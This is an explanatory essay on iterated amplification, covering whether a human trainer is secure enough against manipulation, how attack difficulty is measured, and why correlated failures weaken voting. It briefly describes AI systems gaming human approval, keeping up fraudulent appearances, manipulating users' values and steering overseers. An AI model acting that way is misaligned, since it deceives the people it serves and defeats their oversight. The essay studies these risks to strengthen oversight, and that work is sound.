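# Can humans serve as a secure starting policy for iterated amplification?

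## What is iterated amplification, and why does it start with a human?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no single person could carry out or check. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), described it in a series of online essays, and OpenAI, where he then worked, published the first experiments in October 2018. The method starts by training a model to imitate one person. Copies of the model then help that person with harder questions, a new model learns to imitate the person working with these helpers, and the cycle repeats. The final system's standard for a good answer originates with that person, so it matters a great deal how easily somebody could trick them.

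Iterated amplification was developed because some tasks lack a good training signal, a way of telling a learning system how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the signal comes from. A short program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or say whether a car is driving well. But nobody can score the plans for a city's transit system with much confidence, and waiting to see how the city fares would take ten years for each data point. Developers in this position tend to use a measurable proxy, such as user satisfaction, which is a poor thing to optimise hard.

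### One question through two rounds

Call the human H and the model X. H receives a question and may put several subquestions to copies of X, reading each reply before choosing the next subquestion. H then writes an answer. This working team of H and the copies is the amplified system, Amplify(H, X). X trains on the team's questions and answers by ordinary supervised learning, until it gives in one step roughly what H reached only after a consultation. That compression is distillation. If Xₜ is the model after t rounds, the next model is

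Xₜ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₜ)).

Christiano and colleagues show how a person might split the transit problem into smaller questions, such as which of two designs would cost less to build and run.

In round one, X is random and its replies are useless, so H works alone. H would do badly on the whole comparison but can manage small questions, such as what three kilometres of tunnel should cost given the price of a similar tunnel elsewhere, or what a year of track maintenance costs on a line of a given length. X trains on many of these answers and learns to answer such questions as H would.

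In round two, H compares the costs of the designs. H asks X for the price of the tunnels, the stations and the yearly upkeep under each design, and for the cost of the disruption while the streets are closed. H then adds these up, deciding how much a sum due in thirty years should count relative to the same sum today. X trains on the result and can then answer the cost comparison directly. In some later round, H can use that comparison as a single subquestion when working out which design is better.

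Real training would need many more rounds than this, and the rounds would overlap because the asking, answering and learning all run in parallel. But in each round, the copies working together only need to do a little better than one copy alone. If ten copies do 10% better, X can learn from something better than itself.

If H consults ten copies each time and every distillation is perfect, the first model stands in for one person, the second for 11, the third for 111 and the fourth for 1,111. With k copies, the model after t rounds stands in for (kᵗ − 1)/(k − 1) people.

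Repeating this process without end gives what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. Written out in full, HCH is an enormous tree of people who ask one another questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as the fixed point of the amplification step, meaning that another round would not change a model that already imitates HCH perfectly. Nobody could reach it in practice, because that would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. It is useful as a thought experiment because if HCH would behave badly, imitation training that went exactly to plan would still head towards something bad. Hubinger thinks HCH's behaviour is likely to depend heavily on which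 humans are in the tree and what policy they follow.

### Why the loop needs a human at all

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved by a very similar loop. A slow search guided by a neural network found better moves than the network would have found alone, and the network then trained to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who won, so lost games would eventually expose a blind spot in the network. Iterated amplification has no such external check. In the transit example, no outside fact settles how to weigh costs in thirty years against costs today, so H decides, and X learns H's standard along with the skill.

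Ajeya Cotra gives a second reason to begin with a person in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme. A system free to pursue a broad objective may become very capable, but it may also pursue a slightly wrong objective with disastrous results. Training a system to copy human behaviour narrowly is safer but keeps it near human ability. The loop is meant to start with this safer kind of system and make it more capable through teamwork.

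Cotra writes that for this to succeed, distillation and amplification must both preserve alignment, and at least some people must be capable enough that, with enough helpers, memory and time, they could reach any level of ability. She warns that this list is probably incomplete, and it doesn't address how hard it would be to turn the original human's judgment against its purpose. The conditions on distillation and amplification each assume an agent that is already aligned, and the condition on people concerns their ability.

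The human also has to split problems up safely. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) treats this as the weak point of the method, arguing that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks. That worry is mostly about competence, but a person who is very good at splitting up problems could still fall for a well-made lie in one of the pieces.

The 2018 experiments leave all of this open because no human took part in them. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, including finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program acted as H. The program made between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions per task. Ordinary supervised learning, which needs the correct answers, used tens of millions of examples, and the loop did nearly as well with at worst a modest slowdown. This is decent evidence that the loop can stay stable without any outside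 signal, but it is no evidence about people. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that using an actual human would have introduced complications, and leaves that for later.

When the replies from X were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. This is a sensible guard against a helper that is often wrong, as X was early in training, but a much weaker one against replies that somebody has designed to look consistent.

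### What the model inherits from the human

Suppose that some message reliably makes H behave badly. It might be a trick or a threat, or simply something so strange that H stops thinking straight. It might also exploit a bug in the form through which H enters answers, since H, as a starting policy, includes the instructions, the interface and the time limit as well as the person. (A policy is just a rule that maps each input to a response.)

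A model that imitates H will tend to do what H does, including the wrong thing H does on this message, and a more accurate imitation will copy that lapse more accurately. To save the human's time, Christiano and colleagues' 2018 design also trains a predictor of H's own decisions. When the system generates training data, this predictor chooses the subquestions and combines the replies. Most of the judgments that X learns from would therefore come from an imitation of the human, with H's lapses and possibly some new ones.

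Training for approval, in which the model produces whatever H would rate highly, adds a different problem. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would work this way, with the amplified system supplying a reward for X to maximise. Suppose one plan in a million contains a pitch that H would greatly overrate. A colleague who brings H a dozen plans will almost never include such a plan, but a training process that tries ten million should find about ten, and it will keep them because H scores them highest. No part of the process has to intend any deception. The arithmetic is only an illustration, since real training does not draw plans at random. It moves towards whatever has scored well so far, so it could reach such a plan much sooner. Christiano and colleagues warn of this outcome for systems that maximise user ratings, which may keep up fraudulent appearances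 or manipulate users into rating them well.

A reader commenting on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* proposed separate names for the two designs, because they considered the imitating version safe and the reward-maximising version unsafe. The designs do differ in that an imitator has no incentive to search for H's weak spots. But "safe" seems too strong, because an imitator in use receives inputs from other people and AI systems, some of which may have searched for those weak spots.

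Other weaknesses come from the model X rather than the human. H might ignore a line of garbled characters, while X produces something harmful in response because it saw nothing like it in training. Or X might learn a goal that fits all of its training examples but conflicts with H's wishes after training. Hubinger classes such failures as problems of inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective it was trained on. Outer alignment concerns whether that objective is good, which for an imitating model depends on whether HCH is good.

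Christiano made much the same distinction in 2016 when he described security amplification, which means combining copies of a policy into a system that is harder to attack than one copy. The plan is to train a model on a human, combine copies of it so that the human's weaknesses become harder to reach, train a new model on the combination, and repeat. The models need not become more capable, because the purpose is to gradually reduce the flaws that came from the human. The procedure does not remove flaws introduced by the learning process or limits on what the model can represent, which he left to other techniques. It also does not protect an overseer from the model they are training. The final system could therefore be unsafe even if the human were perfectly secure, and an insecure human could be enough to make it unsafe.

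### The claim of October 2016

On 26 October 2016, Christiano wrote that security amplification is probably possible only if the initial system is secure enough. By security he meant how difficult it is to find an input on which a policy behaves badly. Amplification is unlikely to work if random inputs already make the policy fail with significant probability. He judged that humans "suffice to get the ball rolling", because one can set up a policy H that other humans can't reliably exploit.

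Christiano gave no measurement for this claim and no figure for how much security is enough. The claim allows for a person who errs now and then, since chance errors are a matter of reliability, which he treats as a separate problem with its own remedy. It doesn't cover every person in every state of mind, because H is designed, and a careful person with good instructions and plenty of time is a different policy from the same person in a hurry.

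More importantly, the starting human is only expected to be secure against other humans. A finished system would have to withstand optimisers much stronger than any person, and Christiano did not suggest that an unaided human could do that. He hoped that each round of amplification would multiply the difficulty of an attack, so that a system that at first resists only human attackers could come to resist far stronger ones. His candidate for the multiplying step was meta-execution, in which each worker sees only small pieces of a problem. The argument can fail if people are easier for other people to exploit than he supposed, or if amplification cannot begin to multiply the difficulty of attacks from the level of security that people actually have.

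### Where the approach stands in 2025 and 2026

Iterated amplification now survives mainly as one of a family of methods called scalable or amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plans include amplified oversight among the defences against misaligned models, and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment project helped to fund a new protocol in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026). Some work also descends directly from the 2018 paper, such as *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which accumulates a user's simple choices and rankings across a tree of small tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production, though laboratories do not publish everything about how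 they train their models.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement". They collected answers from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related questions. In one condition, an AI system split each task into parts, offered its own answers where it was confident and left the rest to people. Overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that the model Gemini got wrong on its own, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison between conditions is observational, and the AI split the tasks, whereas in Christiano's scheme the human does.

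## What does it mean for human judgment to be secure?

Christiano measures a policy's security by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the probability that a random input is bad. He considers difficulty the more meaningful measure because a bad input does harm only if it is found. If finding one is exponentially hard, in practice nobody will find one, even though bad inputs exist.

### Rare inputs and hidden inputs

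Two hypothetical clerks guard confidential files and answer written requests. The erratic clerk hands over the files in response to 1% of all possible messages, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The gullible clerk hands them over only when a message reads "this is an emergency". There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible messages of that length using 26 letters and a space, so the gullible clerk is far safer if we measure safety by the share of messages that release the files. But a thief who can send only one message has a 1% chance against the erratic clerk and a much better chance against the gullible one, because claiming an emergency is among the first things a thief would try.

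The erratic clerk isn't secure either. A thief who can send 100 random messages and read the replies has about a 63% chance of getting the files. So a policy with a large share of bad inputs is always easy to attack, because random guessing will soon find one, but a policy can be easy to attack even if its share of bad inputs is small.

A policy is secure only if its bad inputs are hard to find by any method. Suppose a clerk hands over the files only to someone who writes down the two large prime factors of a certain 600-digit number. The factors would fit on one page and the clerk could check them by multiplying, but nobody knows a way to find them with today's computers. Christiano hoped that repeated amplification would eventually produce a policy like this, for which attacks exist but nobody can find them.

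The share of bad inputs is still the right thing to measure when nothing is searching for them. For AI models, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of rare catastrophic behaviour without finding any input that causes it, since the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. The same problem arises with people. Testers who sent a clerk 10,000 random messages and never got the files could conclude that the share of bad messages is probably below 0.03%. But the gullible clerk would almost certainly pass this test, so they would have learned very little about how the clerk they tested would fare against a clever thief.

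### What counts as behaving badly

In 2016, Christiano called the phrase "behaves badly" slippery and expected each domain might need its own definition. Intuitively, he meant that the policy fails to do even roughly what we want. In 2018, he narrowed the definition to conversations over a text channel. In that setting, an agent behaves well if it cooperates with the person at the other end, which includes being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes the agent stop cooperating.

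Most human errors are honest mistakes rather than the result of attacks. Suppose H misreads a figure while estimating the price of a tunnel, and the estimate comes out ten times too high. H would probably read the figure correctly on another day, as would most other copies of H, so comparing several answers would expose the error.

Or suppose H knows nothing about the ground under the river. Every copy will then give a poor estimate, and comparing the estimates won't improve them, but each copy is still trying to help and can say that it doesn't know enough. H lacks a skill, which a better-informed helper or a reference book could make up for.

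Now suppose that an argument in a consultant's report convinces H that the transit authority is evil and that H ought to sabotage its plans. H gives a false estimate on purpose, and so does every other copy that reads the report. In Christiano's own example, a clever argument persuades a copy of him to sabotage the group it works in, and showing the argument to ten copies produces ten saboteurs. He contrasted this with an irresistible urge to watch the world burn that might strike him on one day in a million. Such an urge is unlikely to strike several copies at once, so a large group could probably contain it.

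The two definitions differ when somebody fools H without turning H against anyone. If the report contains a convincing forged survey, H will give a wrong estimate in good faith. Every copy would make the same mistake, but the 2018 definition doesn't count this as an attack because they are all still cooperating. The 2016 definition does, if the error is large enough. The difference matters for approval training, which can exploit H by finding bad plans that H sincerely admires. Somebody could be very hard to turn into a saboteur and still be quite easy to fool, so the starting human needs to meet the wider 2016 definition.

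### Measuring difficulty in bits

In 2018 Christiano also tried to quantify how hard a query is to find. He began with a reference distribution, µ, which gives every possible query a probability. He imagined being asked to pick a query at random, and choosing at random among all the strategies he might use, except any that were actively evil. With 5% probability he would write a string of random characters, with 2% he would ask about an event in his life, with 15% he would sort the possible questions into a hierarchy and flip a coin at each branch, and with 80% he would do something else. These figures are rough and add up to 102%. He also stipulated that half the time he would take a query that comes up while answering another random query, so that the subquestions amplification produces are well represented.

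If µ(Q) is the probability of drawing the query Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the answer is in bits, and each extra bit means the query is half as likely. A query that turns up once in a million samples has about 20 bits (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9), and one that turns up once in a billion has about 30.

Unlike a plain count of bad inputs, µ accounts for how easy the gullible clerk's weakness is to guess. If all messages of the right length were equally likely, "this is an emergency" would have 95 bits, the same as any line of gibberish of that length. But people do write that sentence, so it might well come up once in a million samples from µ, which would make it a 20-bit query. The gibberish would have about 100 bits, because only the random-character strategy is likely to produce it.

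A real attacker often has many messages that would do equally well. To cover this, Christiano defined complexity for a whole distribution of queries, η (eta), as

k(η) = the maximum over Q of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)).

Informally, this is the logarithm of the number of samples from µ someone would need to get one sample from η. Suppose a swindler picks at random from 1,000 versions of a story, each of which appears once in a billion samples from µ. Each version has 30 bits. But η gives each version a probability of 1/1,000, which is a million times its probability under µ, so the distribution has only 20 bits. The distribution has fewer bits because it is easier to come up with some version of the story than with one exact wording.

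Because the formula takes a maximum, a single rare message can distort the result. If the swindler sends 100 bits of gibberish once in every thousand attempts, k(η) jumps from 20 to about 90 bits, though the scheme is hardly any harder to carry out. Christiano suggested that a smoothed version might be more useful. This is the lowest complexity of any distribution within a small distance ε (epsilon) of η. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Dropping the gibberish changes the swindler's distribution by only 0.001, so with ε set at 0.001 the complexity falls back to 20 bits.

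Christiano wrote of this formula, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use," and said he expected others could improve on it. He thought a better definition would depend on splitting questions up so that the links between questions and subquestions form a "small set expander", a network in which any small group of points has many connections leading out of it.

Using the formula to judge human attackers raises a further problem, because the distribution µ leaves out actively evil strategies, such as a swindler's. A well-known confidence trick might almost never turn up among Christiano's benign queries, which would give it a high complexity, yet a swindler could copy it out of a book. Guided search also makes attacks easier to find. Christiano guessed that even a little selection pressure would turn them up ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, which takes roughly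 3 to 10 bits off the difficulty. Query complexity is probably best read as the difficulty of finding an attack by blind search, which is harder than the task facing anyone who means harm.

### Difficult for whom?

Christiano acknowledged that difficulty, like capability, is not a single scale. A stranger might find it almost impossible to forge a convincing memo from H's manager, while a colleague could do it in ten minutes. An attack that takes a million attempts is infeasible for someone writing letters but practical for a program that can query a model of H. For security amplification to work, he required only that each step significantly increase some notion of difficulty.

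Iterated amplification produces models of H. Anyone who obtained one could test millions of messages on it without making H suspicious, then send H only the message that worked. This would make ordinary people much more dangerous to H. Christiano claims that humans can't reliably exploit H, but he doesn't say what tools these humans might have. The claim is easiest to defend if they have no tools and a limited number of attempts.

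The word "reliably" also matters, because a trick's average success rate across many people doesn't show how consistently it works on any one of them. If a trick works 2% of the time, anyone who hears it might have a 2% chance of falling for it on a given day, and consulting several copies of H would usually expose it. Or 2% of people might fall for it every time. The trick would then be harmless to most candidates for H, but if H were one of the 2%, every copy would fall for it.

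People are only the first attackers that the scheme has to deal with. In a discussion around the time of the 2016 claim, Christiano said he would be happy if the finished system could withstand adversaries as smart as the best AI that could be built with available computing resources. He didn't ask for more because a sufficiently powerful adversary can always break a system's physical security. He thought ordinary security holes were a problem because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

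Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a persistent critic of the scheme, replied that limiting the adversary like this didn't seem to make the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One is to prove that it is secure, but it is very hard to state formally what "no smarter than the best AI" means, let alone use it in a proof. The other is to find the vulnerabilities before the attacker does, and nobody can count on doing that against an attacker who is even slightly smarter. If a human judge has to decide what counts as a catastrophic failure, there will also be failures that the judge doesn't recognise.

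Christiano replied that he did not have a solution "or anything close", only a candidate approach. He wanted to preserve the property that a policy behaves acceptably, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. If most inputs are fine initially, each round of amplification might shrink the set of bad inputs until finding one becomes exponentially hard. This answers part of Dai's objection, because nobody would need to identify each bad input. But Christiano pointed out that the argument makes no use of the limit on the attacker's strength.

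### Dai's objection about human values

Dai later argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (16 December 2018) that people may be much less secure than their everyday behaviour suggests. Machine learning systems often have adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, sometimes very slightly, so that the system gets them badly wrong. They also tend to fail when conditions differ from those they trained under. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems.

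One of his two problems can arise even with an AI that sincerely wants to help. Such an AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer them pleasures that some part of their motivation can't resist. In trying to find out what somebody most wants, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to that person's values. If the person asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

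The other problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve somebody else. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily measure success, by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values or started doing things useful to the attacker. A defending AI has no such test, since nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information in general. Cutting off all outside contact would block the manipulation but also stop the person from learning anything that might improve their values.

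One respondent, who wrote an AI safety newsletter, thought the analogy was weaker than it looked because people can reason explicitly and often know the limits of their own knowledge, so they should be able to notice when something is off. Dai agreed that quick intuition and slow reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he pointed out that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe, and that one can be confident enough to override the other. He concluded that this mechanism may protect people from other people "a lot of the time" but seemed unlikely to work under heavier optimisation.

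For the starting human, that nearly agrees with Christiano, whose standard was also security against human attackers. But Dai also suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could be cases of humans exploiting other humans. If he is right, the checks can fail on a very large scale without any AI, and anyone making a claim about what people can withstand has to explain why H would do better than the millions of people for whom the checks failed.

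The respondent also argued that explicit reasoning has let people function safely in environments very unlike the one in which they evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures nearly identical to their training data. This is decent evidence that human judgment doesn't fail as soon as things become unfamiliar. It is weaker evidence that human judgment can withstand deliberate attack, because most of the unfamiliar things people have coped with, such as cities and aeroplanes, were not built to mislead them.

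Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what the comparison with machine learning added. Dai answered that he used to think of human failures as software bugs, which show up in rare edge cases. The comparison had led him to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

The main crux seems to be which of Dai's two pictures is right. If the earlier one is, an attacker has to search for scattered vulnerabilities, and H could be quite secure. If the later one is, an attacker only has to move H far enough from familiar situations, in almost any direction. H would behave much the same on ordinary questions in either case, so a good record at work or in public life can't settle which picture is right. Christiano described his disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative,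 over how important and tractable the various problems are.

Another commenter asked how values could have adversarial examples, since a person's values are the standard for calling a judgment wrong. Dai had no formal answer, but he suggested that values apply to people's mental models of a situation, and that the process that builds these models can be fooled. For example, many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges how much good a donation does. The puzzle is less troubling for H because H is doing a job for somebody else. H's judgment can be bad by the standard of what the designers wanted, or of what H would endorse after careful thought.

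In a neighbouring thread that week, Christiano added that people play two roles in iterated amplification. Some, including H, train the system to reason cooperatively. Others are the users the finished system tries to help. Much of Dai's post is about users, whose values could go astray even if the system works as intended, and a secure H would not solve that. But Christiano agreed that the trainers' weaknesses have to be dealt with for the method to produce an AI that tries to do what its users want.

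### H is a designed policy

The designers of an amplification scheme can choose H and the conditions under which H works, though not their users. In 2018, Christiano considered how complex the simplest attack on an unaided human would be. He noted that the answer would vary from person to person, so he pictured a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher who had been briefed on every problem that he and others could think of.

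H would have some advantages over people drawn into a cult. People usually join cults over months, often when they are lonely, among others whose affection they come to need. H could work for a limited time, through text alone, with no reason to please whoever wrote the text and a clear warning that some of it may be intended to mislead. H could also have permission to stop and report that something seems wrong. These conditions would remove much of what human manipulators normally rely on, though they would not make H immune to a very good argument.

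These precautions have drawbacks. A person who refused every request would be very hard to trick but completely useless, and by the 2016 definition would be behaving badly on nearly all inputs. Attackers can also exploit rules for refusing. If H has to stop whenever an argument looks manipulative, an attacker can keep H from acting on a sound argument by making it look manipulative.

The newsletter writer hoped that training the supervisors would remove their safety problems, since that would make the technical side of alignment much easier. Christiano expected training to help but thought that most of them clearly could not be removed, so the system would also have to use people in a way that tolerates their remaining weaknesses.

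Dai had proposed going much further three days before his post on the two problems. He described an idealised human as a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. It would live in a familiar and supportive virtual environment with other emulated people, protected from manipulation by powerful outsiders. An AI could then answer ultimately to a group of these idealised humans. Dai considered it impractical to run them directly, so his AI would meanwhile learn from real humans and treat what it learned as a hint about what the idealised ones would want.

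The designers select and brief H, so evidence about average people bears only indirectly on Christiano's claim. A study in which half the volunteers fall for a trick doesn't refute it, because a briefed researcher with time to think might see through the same trick. But if anyone who succumbs can be dismissed afterwards as the wrong person, or as having worked in the wrong conditions, no experiment could count against the claim. To avoid this, the designers would have to write down who H is and how H works before anyone attacks H. Christiano's two essays only outline such a description.

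## How secure must the starting human be for amplification to help?

Amplification can make a policy more reliable only if the policy is already fairly reliable, and Christiano expected security to work the same way. Chance failures are much easier to reason about than attacks, and in a simple case we can calculate how reliable the policy must be for amplification to help.

### A threshold for chance failures

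Suppose each copy of H gives a bad answer with probability ε, whatever the question. Dividing a question among several copies makes a bad final answer more likely. If the question has ten parts and one bad answer spoils the whole, then with ε at 1% the final answer will be bad almost 10% of the time. A model trained on these results would fail about as often, and ten copies of that model working together would fail about 63% of the time.

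The usual remedy is to have three copies answer each part and let the majority win. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail, which has probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

This is about 3ε² when ε is small. Combining ten such results makes failure about ten times as likely, so one full round changes the failure probability from ε to roughly 30ε².

Copies that start with a 1% failure rate improve to about 0.3% after one round, 0.03% after two and 0.0002% after three. Copies that start at 5% worsen to 7%, then 13%, 39% and 98%. The break-even point is near 3.5%, and copies that start even slightly above it also end up failing almost every time, though this takes more rounds than it would from a much worse start.

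The 3.5% figure depends on the design as well as the person. If a question has n parts, the break-even point is roughly 1/(3n), so a design with 100 parts would need copies that fail less than about 0.3% of the time. Holding more votes would relax this requirement but take more work.

### What the vote takes for granted

Counting votes works when there is one right answer and every good copy gives it, but open-ended questions are harder. On 20 October 2016, six days before his claim about human security, Christiano proposed a version of voting for them. Three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the most approved.

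Now the good agents have to recognise good proposals. With three agents, the chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the system then picked a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single agent. If the bad proposal instead wins a fraction q of the time when one agent is bad, the vote fails with probability of about 3qε + 3ε², and a ten-part design improves only if q + ε is below 1/30. Even agents that fail one time in a thousand would get worse with each round if they let more than about 3% of bad proposals through.

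Christiano gave an extreme case in which voting can't help. There are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents with good answers can't tell that the other good answers are good, voting can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. Two people in a discussion with a malicious superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted. Even if they rejected its proposal, it could steer them towards whichever of their own two proposals had a flaw too subtle for them to notice. If one bad agent can manipulate the other two, voting could make failure more likely than asking one agent, since the chance of at least one bad agent among three is about 3ε. Long tasks are also difficult because an agent may choose a first step as part of a plan that only it knows. The agents would have to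 agree on a plan so that the others could continue if one failed.

All of this discussion takes time that the agents could have spent on the question. Christiano therefore treated the scheme as a trade. Voting divides the failure rate by some factor R and costs an amount Δ of capability, while joining the copies' work adds Δ′ of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′. To come out ahead on both, the scheme needs

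Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, if each layer of voting halves the failure rate, a design that joins ten parts needs four layers to make up the loss, because three layers reduce the rate only eightfold. Four layers with three voters each would take 81 copies for every part. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible, though "definitely not a sure thing".

### Why voting does not help against an attack

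The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose instead that H always fails on a particular 1% of questions and never on the rest. The average failure rate is the same, but all three copies now fail on the same questions, so the vote also fails 1% of the time. Joining ten parts then raises the failure rate to almost 10%, compared with 0.3% if the copies failed independently. If each copy fails 60% of the time on a question, voting raises the failure rate to about 65%.

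An attacker would choose exactly these questions, and Christiano's ten saboteurs, having all read the same argument, would vote unanimously for sabotage.

Using ten different people instead of ten copies of one might fix this. Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student, before Knight and Leveson ran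 it on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. Given how often each of the two failed, chance alone would probably not have made them fail together even once.

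About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that testing may catch individual slips but leave common misconceptions in place. They did not think the written requirements were to blame. If testing does leave common misconceptions in place, training and testing H could remove mainly the errors that a vote would have caught anyway.

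This was one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Later studies also found correlated failures, in varying amounts, and Shape of Code suggests that the error rate may have been higher in 1986 because the programmers were students. I think it matters more that nobody was attacking the programs. Only two of a million random inputs defeated eight programs, but an attacker who knew of those inputs could send them every time.

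The experiment also gives some support to training the system with different people. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, while a vote among 27 copies of one faulty program would have failed whenever that program did. Diversity could therefore help against tricks that work on only a minority of the people who train the system, but not much against tricks that work on most people.

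After the first distillation, though, the voters are models, which may have more in common than students do. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

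Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. That is a useful gain for an engineer, and Ron and colleagues present it as one. But if the same programs had failed independently, the average group would have had only about 0.3 failures. A threefold reduction isn't enough if the next step combines ten answers and makes failure ten times as likely.

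It would also be very hard to show that failures are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. The same problem applies to people, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to observe in any practical number of trials.

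### The simplest attack and the smallest question

Christiano's argument for security, which he set out in 2018, doesn't rely on outvoting copies that have fallen for an attack. It relies on breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain one. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single person, measured in bits by how rarely it would turn up among ordinary questions. Some questions are too simple to break down any further, and k⁰ is the complexity up to which this is so. The argument needs

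kᴬ > k⁰.

Suppose this holds and somebody sends a group of people a question of complexity kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. The group breaks the question into pieces less complex than kᴬ, so none of them can be an attack. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than kᴬ. The next round builds a group out of such groups, which should be even harder to attack.

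The gullible clerk gives up the files when he reads a 20-bit message. If the clerks can keep splitting questions until each piece is 15 bits, no clerk has to see the whole message. If they have to stop at 25 bits, the whole message may reach one of them, and hiring more clerks won't prevent that.

To turn this hope into a proof, Christiano wrote, somebody would have to do five things:

1. define a procedure for breaking questions down;
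2. define an appropriate measure of complexity;
3. show that every question above k⁰ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
4. show that every question below k⁰ is safe;
5. show that a group behaves cooperatively as long as all its members do.

His candidate procedure was meta-execution, and he expected to replace his measure of complexity. Whether the simple questions are safe is mostly an empirical matter, and he thought red teams could search them for attacks.

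Even a perfectly secure human could be a bad starting policy, because the group's cooperation is a separate problem, which Christiano called an important open question. One worker might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values. Another might then ask which action is best according to that description. Each question is innocent, but together they lead the group to optimise a description that could be wrong, without checking back with the user. Christiano did not think good sense alone would prevent this, because the human would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the trouble.

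### When is a subquestion simpler than its parent?

The requirement that pieces be strictly simpler has some mathematics behind it. Half the questions drawn from Christiano's reference distribution µ arise while answering another random question. Let Q′ be a subquestion, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that can give rise to it, each of which has N subquestions. One way to draw Q′ from µ is to

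- choose this strategy, with probability 1/2;
- draw one of the possible parents, Qᵢ, with probability µ(Qᵢ);
- pick Q′ from the parent's N subquestions, with probability 1/N.

Multiplying these and adding up over all possible parents gives

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N.

The left side is larger because µ can also produce Q′ in other ways. Complexity is the negative logarithm of µ, so Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this as long as Q has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the possible parents. This condition means that someone who saw only the subquestion would have little chance of guessing its parent.

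If N = 16, that chance must be at most 1 in 32. Since 32 = 2⁵, each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

Suppose H, working on a transit plan, asks what three kilometres of tunnel should cost. Many other projects could raise the same subquestion. If it has 1,024 possible parent questions of 30 bits each, their total probability is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰. Dividing by 32 gives 2⁻²⁵, so the subquestion has less than 25 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than its parent. With only eight possible parents, the same calculation shows only that the subquestion has less than 32 bits, so it might be no simpler than its parent.

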